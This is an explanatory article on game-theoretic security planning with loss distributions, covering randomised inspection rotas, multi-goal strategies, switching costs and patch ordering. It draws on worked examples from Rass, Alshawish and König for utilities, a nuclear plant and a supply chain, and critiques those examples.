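The word "assurance" is misleading. According to the manual by Rass and colleagues, it assumes an attacker who plays the equilibrium strategy of a game about that goal alone, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the recommended defence and cause more damage. For the water utility, the assurance is a 52.2% chance of a 3-million repair, but the attacker can raise this to 73.3%. A provider should therefore fix the recommended defence and calculate the loss distribution for each attack, which another function in the package can do. The reported best reply alone may not be reliable here, because both attacks give a 1/6 chance of a 10-million repair and a tiny rounding error could make the wrong one look worse.

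Bürgin examined version 2.0.0 of the package and found that it appeared to solve only the worst-class game when there was no equilibrium. The documentation of the later version describes the full series of linear programs. The two accounts may be compatible, because the programs after the first cannot change the defence if the worst-class game has only one solution. The table with ties is a better test, because every defence solves its worst-class game but the full series should return 4/9.

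The manual also says that the package's results are Nash equilibria for games with a single goal. This is true for tables of numbers, but it cannot be true for every table of distributions, as the water utility example shows.

### Several goals at once

A utility usually cares about more than repair costs. Suppose that it also counts the hours its customers spend without water and the percentage of customers who lose confidence in it. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented table uses the average of each:

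| | Cost (million euros) | Hours without water | Confidence lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team at station, attack on station | 3.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Team at station, attack on control centre | 3.9 | 6 | 10 |
| Team at control centre, attack on station | 4.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Team at control centre, attack on control centre | 2.1 | 4 | 3 |

Rass's answer is a multi-goal security strategy, a defence with a separate guarantee for each goal. As Rass and König define it, no attack may exceed any guarantee, and some attack must reach each one. The defence must also be efficient, meaning that any other defence would break at least one guarantee.

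To find such a strategy, Rass imagines one attacker for each goal. One cares only about cost, another only about hours without water, and a third only about public confidence. The defender faces all three with a single mixed strategy. A defence is a multi-goal security strategy exactly when it is the defender's part of a Pareto–Nash equilibrium in this larger game. For a game with numbers in its cells, the provider can give goal g a positive weight w_g and solve one linear program:

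minimise Σ_g w_g v_g, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ a_ij^(g) ≤ v_g for every goal g and every attack j.

Here a_ij^(g) is the loss for goal g in cell (i, j), and v_g is the guarantee for that goal.

If the utility values an hour without water at 0.1 million euros and a percentage point of lost confidence at 0.2 million, it should inspect the station on 84% of days. This schedule guarantees an average of at most 3.6 million euros in costs, 9.9 hours without water and an 8.9% loss of confidence. If the utility values a percentage point of lost confidence at 0.4 million, it should inspect the station on only 11% of days, so it should try a range of weights before it relies on either schedule.

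The imagined attackers make the calculation pessimistic, because the 9.9 hours come from an attack on the station and the 8.9% from an attack on the control centre, and a single attack cannot cause both. With the original weights, the three guarantees add up to 6.38 million, but the highest average loss one attack can cause against this defence is 5.96 million. If the utility first adds up the weighted goals in each cell and then plans for a single attacker, it inspects the station on 68% of days and can guarantee an average loss of at most 5.43 million.

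The single-attacker calculation is therefore better if the utility trusts its weights and expects one attack at a time. Modelling separate attackers makes more sense if departments need limits they can rely on individually. It does not show which attack is worst overall, because the package returns one worst case per goal. Rass and König recommend combining the goals into a single game to find that attack.

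Some goals should not be traded off against others through weights. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* gives the example of a factory robot that must first avoid injuring people, with cost and correct operation as lower priorities. The successive linear programs can handle this if each step minimises one goal instead of one loss class. But the first goal then has absolute priority over the others, just as the worst loss does under the tail order.

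## Carrying out the defence, and what applications to infrastructure found

The water utility can carry out the defence (1/3, 2/3) by rolling a die. Each morning the team goes to the pumping station on a one or a two and to the control centre on any other number. Rass describes the same procedure for software updates. If the game gives patching a probability of 60%, the administrator flips a biased coin each day to decide whether to look for patches.

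The main difficulty is following the draw without adjusting it. In about 6% of weeks, the die will send the team to the control centre every day, and a manager who "corrects" such runs makes the rota predictable. Quotas also make it predictable. If the utility promises exactly ten station days a month and uses them up by the 25th, an attacker who has kept count knows where the team will be for the rest of the month.

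Spot checks and similar actions can start at any moment. As an alternative to a daily draw, Rass suggests drawing the waiting time until the next action from an exponential distribution, so that an attacker who has just seen a check learns nothing about when the next one will come. His formula for the waiting time is −p·log(U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, but for p actions a day it should be −log(U)/p days. With his version, a check meant to happen once every ten days would happen ten times a day.

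If a mixed strategy randomises over many defensive arrangements, staff have to learn all of them. *The Price of Usability* looks for strategies that are simpler to operate and tests them on passenger screening at airports. Finding the best of these is NP-hard. The simpler strategies typically gave only slightly less protection.

### The cost of moving between defences

Moving a team or reconfiguring a server costs money, which the loss table leaves out. A simple model adds the expected cost of a move to the expected loss:

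Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ s_ij,

where s_ij is the cost of changing from defence i to defence j, and each day's draw is independent of the last. The provider has to put both amounts on the same footing, because the water utility's losses are per attack but it may pay for a move every day.

Suppose one attack comes every 30 days. The expected-loss defence keeps the team at the station on 84% of days and moves it about eight times per attack. At 2,000 euros a move, this adds only 16,000 euros to an expected loss of 3.612 million. *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (2021) examines how the best strategies change when all such costs are multiplied by a common factor, as they might be if fuel prices rose. For the water utility, the best strategy stays the same until a move costs about 35,700 euros, above which the team should stay at the station permanently.

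The jump occurs because the switching cost is highest when the defender divides attention equally between the two sites and zero when it always defends the same one. This cost is quadratic in the probabilities and can make the defender's problem nonconvex, so a local optimum may not be the global one. *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs* treats this form of the problem for network security.

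A rota can also save money by changing more slowly. *Security from the Adversary's Inertia* (2018) considers an attacker who sees the guard's position once and then needs time to mount the attack. The defender therefore doesn't have to make a fresh random choice every day. It only needs a rota in which, after k days, the chance of finding the guard in each place is nearly the same wherever the guard started. The rota is a Markov chain, so each day's probabilities depend only on the guard's position the day before. The influence of the starting point shrinks at least as fast as a constant times |λ₂|ᵏ, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of daily transition probabilities.

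The water utility could keep its team where it is with probability one half and otherwise draw a site with the usual 84–16 odds. This would halve the number of moves and give λ₂ = 0.5. If the attacker's information is three days old, the expected loss rises by 42,000 euros per attack, from 3.612 to 3.654 million. If it is one day old, the rise is 168,000 euros. When each move costs 20,000 euros, the slower rota saves about 81,000 euros per attack, so it is worthwhile if the information is three days old but not if it is one day old. The utility therefore needs some idea of how fast an attacker can act, which is hard to know, and it may easily assume attackers are slower than they are.

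### Dividing the team instead of drawing lots

A manager may prefer to post a third of the inspectors at the station every day and the rest at the control centre. Let F_j(x) be the loss distribution under attack j when a share x of the team is at the station. Drawing lots with probability x gives

x F_j(1) + (1 − x) F_j(0),

while dividing the team gives F_j(x). The two are equal only if the distribution changes in a straight line as inspectors move from one site to the other.

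Here is the chance of a 10-million repair with an even split, using invented figures for the half-teams:

| | Attack on station | Attack on control centre |
|---|---|---|
| Whole team, site chosen by coin toss | 15% | 20% |
| Half-teams that do most of the work of a full one | 12% | 14% |
| Half-teams that achieve little | 19% | 28% |

In the second row, the split beats every possible lottery, since none can guarantee less than 16.7%. In the third, it is much worse than the coin toss. Another advantage of a useful split is that the utility need not keep it secret.

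### Guards in a simulated nuclear power plant

Alshawish tried both approaches on a model of a nuclear power plant with about 180 employees and 15 guards who check badges. The intruders carry stolen or forged badges. His table has eight defences and six attacks. The defences differ in how many inspection rounds each guard makes a day (two, three, five or eight) and in whether the guards choose zones at random or favour sensitive ones. The attacks differ in the number of intruders (5, 10 or 15) and in whether they wander at random or favour sensitive zones.

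The plant has four goals: to detect intruders, limit the damage they do, avoid making employees uncomfortable and keep employees' whereabouts private. Alshawish simulated each pairing 100 times and sorted the results into five classes, numbered 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The discomfort figures also draw on a survey of 35 people, who rated how they would feel after a given number of checks in a day.

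He gave the goals equal weight and solved the game once with the tail order and once with averages:

| Inspection rounds per guard | Tail order | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a day, sensitive zones favoured | 0 | 53.4% |
| 5 a day, sensitive zones favoured | 76.8% | 46.6% |
| 8 a day, sensitive zones favoured | 13.2% | 0 |
| 8 a day, random zones | 10.0% | 0 |

Against the worst attack that each calculation found, the tail-order plan has a better average detection score than the expected-loss plan (3.07 against 3.79) but a worse discomfort score (2.72 against 2.27). Much of the difference arises because the tail-order plan sends each guard on 5.7 rounds a day, compared with 3.9 under the expected-loss plan. The model counts this extra work only through its effect on employees, so the comparison does not show which ranking rule makes better use of a given number of guard hours.

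Alshawish then turned each lottery into a fixed division of the 15 guards. He calls this quasi-purification and had introduced it with Mohamed Amine Abid and Hermann de Meer in a 2019 article in *Computers & Security*. A probability of 76.8%, for example, gives 11.52 guards. Each type of round first gets its whole number of guards, and any guards left over go to the types with the largest fractions. The tail-order plan becomes 12, 2 and 1 guards, and the expected-loss plan becomes 8 and 7.

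Alshawish simulated each division as a ninth defence and solved the games again, expecting the new defence to replace the lottery. It received a probability of 99.5% under the tail order but zero under expected loss, where the original lottery was unchanged. He considers this surprising and takes it as evidence that games with distributions can produce better recommendations.

A less surprising explanation is that losses do not change linearly with the number of guards. The worst average scores for each goal in his tables add up to 10.29 for the expected-loss lottery and 10.50 for the divided team. Dividing the guards therefore produced a slightly worse defence, which justifies its rejection in the second calculation, though part of the gap may be chance because each pairing was run only 100 times. The experiment is a good argument for simulating a divided team before deploying it, but it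 does not show that the lottery was a poor defence.

His other comparisons also favour the tail-order division, but they are weak. To measure how close each plan comes to an ideal result, he takes its best score on each goal across the six attacks, although a security strategy is supposed to limit the worst outcome. He also plots the scores on a radar chart and compares the areas, 10.39 and 10.42. Rearranging the axes raises the second area to 10.45, a larger change than the difference between the plans. All these tests were simulations, so they cannot show how real guards or intruders would behave.

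### Which part of an electricity network to patch first

In a second study, Alshawish ranks security updates for a simplified electricity provider. The table lists eight defences, one for each router or group of computers the provider could patch, and three attacks, one for each way in from the internet. The attacker's target is a substation controller, which an intruder could use to cause a blackout.

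The loss here is the speed of a successful break-in. Alshawish used 1,000 random runs per cell to estimate the time an intruder would need, varying the intruder's skill among other things. He sorted the times into ten risk levels, from more than 540 days (level 1) to two weeks or less (level 10), and then ranked the results using the tail order. After solving the game to select a patch, he removed that patch from the list, updated the network and solved a smaller game, repeating this until he had ranked all eight patches.

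In the first game, patching the substation controller is clearly the best defence. It cuts the average risk level from 6.4 to 4.1. All three routes end at the controller, so an expected-loss calculation might well have ranked it first too, but Alshawish did not make that comparison.

Later games have mixed solutions, which leave three possible orders out of 40,320. The table gives the chance of a risk level of 6 or more, meaning that an intruder needs at most 150 days:

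| Patches installed | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After three patches, the chance is about 22 times as high under order A as under the other two orders. The difference nearly disappears by the end, and Alshawish describes the three orders as having almost the same effect. The procedure evaluates only the next patch, so it doesn't account for a slightly worse second patch making a much better third one possible. A provider with time for three patches should compare sets of three instead of choosing the second at random.

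The study also assumes that each patch removes every known weakness in its part of the network. Alshawish computed the ranking from simulated break-in times and did not test it on a working network.

### A supply chain with artificial numbers

König (2021), in *Simultaneous Treatment of Risk and Resilience*, applies the method to a supply chain. The company can defend it either by redesigning the network to withstand disruptions or by analysing how problems spread through it. The threats are a disruption and an operational failure. Each combination of defence and threat has one distribution for risk and another for resilience, both on a five-level scale.

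The distributions are artificial and reflect what König calls a researcher's best guess. With equal weights for the two goals, the HyRiM package gives a defence that uses the redesign 22% of the time and the analysis 78%. König computed this as an illustration and did not compare it with an expected-loss defence.

A company cannot redesign its supply chain every few weeks. In such cases, König suggests reading the percentages as priorities, so that the analysis comes first. She warns that if the company cannot switch as prescribed, the defence is no longer optimal and the company needs a new analysis.

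Rass gives similar advice about permanent controls. If the game assigns a new firewall a probability of 30%, the company should install it, after any controls with higher probabilities. But the calculation assumed one control at a time. The table doesn't include the losses with all of them in place, and the probabilities don't measure how much each control would add to the others. A safer method is to make each row a complete package of permanent controls that the company can afford, estimate the losses for each package, and choose the one with the best worst case. The patching study comes closer to this, because it estimates the losses again after every patch.

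### Figures to give the managers

Managers who must approve a defence need a few figures from its outcome distribution. Rass suggests the mean, the variance, the chance of a loss in the "high" class or above, and a quantile such as the 95th percentile. The provider should give these figures separately for each attack.

When losses can take only a few values, quantiles can be uninformative. The water utility's 95% loss quantile is 10 million under both the expected-loss defence and the threshold defence, whichever site the attacker strikes. The 80% quantile does distinguish the two defences, since it is 10 million if the attacker strikes the control centre under the expected-loss defence and 3 million for the other three combinations of defence and site.

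The chance of exceeding reserves is often more useful, but it has to cover the whole period for which the reserves must last. Suppose the utility has 12 million euros for two attacks. One 10-million repair is affordable if the other costs 1 million, but not if it costs 3 million. The greatest chance of running out is:

| Attacker's choice of targets | Expected-loss defence (0.84, 0.16) | Threshold defence (1/3, 2/3) |
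|---|---|---|
| Both chosen in advance | 25.3% | 27.2% |
| Second chosen after the first repair bill | 31.5% | 27.2% |

The threshold defence minimises the chance of a 10-million repair in a single attack, but it does slightly worse in the first row because it allows so many 3-million repairs. A utility mainly concerned about its reserves should therefore calculate this chance directly.

### Why the attack probabilities are not a forecast

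The software also returns a probability for each attack. Rass suggests reading it as indicating how likely a threat is in the worst case, and König says the result includes a likelihood assessment. Both descriptions are easy to misunderstand, because the probabilities come from the loss table, not from evidence about attackers.

In the water utility, the attacker strikes the pumping station 72% of the time in the expected-loss game and 67% of the time in the threshold game. The two games differ only in how the defender ranks losses.

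The probabilities may not be unique, as Rass points out. If the modeller replaces the attack on the station with a day attack and a night attack that have the same losses, any division of the 72% between them is equally valid. The software will report one division, and a manager could easily mistake it for evidence that attacks happen mostly at night. In the power plant, the probabilities also differed for each of the four goals.

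### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can change the table and check whether the advice still holds. The rota may change a lot while the protection hardly changes, so the reviewer should also calculate how well the old rota would do in the new table. The first two changes below alter the 20% chance of a 10-million repair when the team is at the control centre and the attacker strikes the station. A shift of five percentage points is close to the standard error from 100 simulation runs. The last change adds an attack on both sites at once, with a 25% chance of a 10-million repair if the team is at the station and 35% if it is at the control centre.

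| Change to the table | Best share of station days | Greatest chance of a 10-million repair | The same, with the old rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 15% instead of 20% | 20% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| 25% instead of 20% | 43% | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Attack on both sites added | 83% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The small shifts change the rota considerably, but keeping the old one adds less than three percentage points to the risk. The omitted attack matters more, because it nearly doubles the risk under the old rota, and even the best new rota cannot bring it back below a quarter. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for missing attacks than refining the rota to the second decimal place.

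The provider should check the class boundaries separately. Suppose the 10-million class contains repairs of 8 and 12 million. A third of the largest repairs at the control centre cost 12 million, but none at the station do. Under the tail order, the team should then never inspect the station, because only an attack on the control centre can cause the new worst loss. A provider whose rota changes this sharply should ask whether the difference between 8 and 12 million deserves absolute priority.

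The reviewer should also solve the game with expected losses. If both methods give nearly the same rota, the choice of ranking rule matters little. If the rotas differ as much as they did for the water utility, managers have to decide whether a smaller chance of a 10-million repair is worth a higher expected loss, which they can do without knowing game theory.

A cautious ranking does not always produce a safer result, especially when the opponent has its own aims. In another of Alshawish's examples, an insurer decides whether to audit a customer who may make a false claim, and both players rank losses with his adjustable order. Against a risk-neutral customer, a risk-averse insurer has a 1.0% chance of the largest loss, while a risk-seeking insurer has a 0.6% chance and a lower average loss. The insurer's attitude also changes the customer's equilibrium behaviour, so a reviewer has to look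 at the final distribution of losses.

### Counting incidents afterwards

Rass proposes testing the method in operation by counting severe incidents before and after a company adopts it. Other companies make poor controls because they face different attacks, so the company is compared with itself. It has to define "severe" in advance, use two periods of equal length, and count incidents with a common cause as one. A statistical test for two Poisson rates then shows whether the number has fallen by more than chance would explain.

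The test can detect an improvement only if there were several severe incidents to begin with. If a utility had four severe incidents in five years and none in the next five, the one-sided probability of a drop this large by chance is 1/16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit. A fall from five to zero or from ten to three would pass. Even then, the attackers may have moved on for other reasons, or the utility may have replaced its oldest pumps in the meantime.
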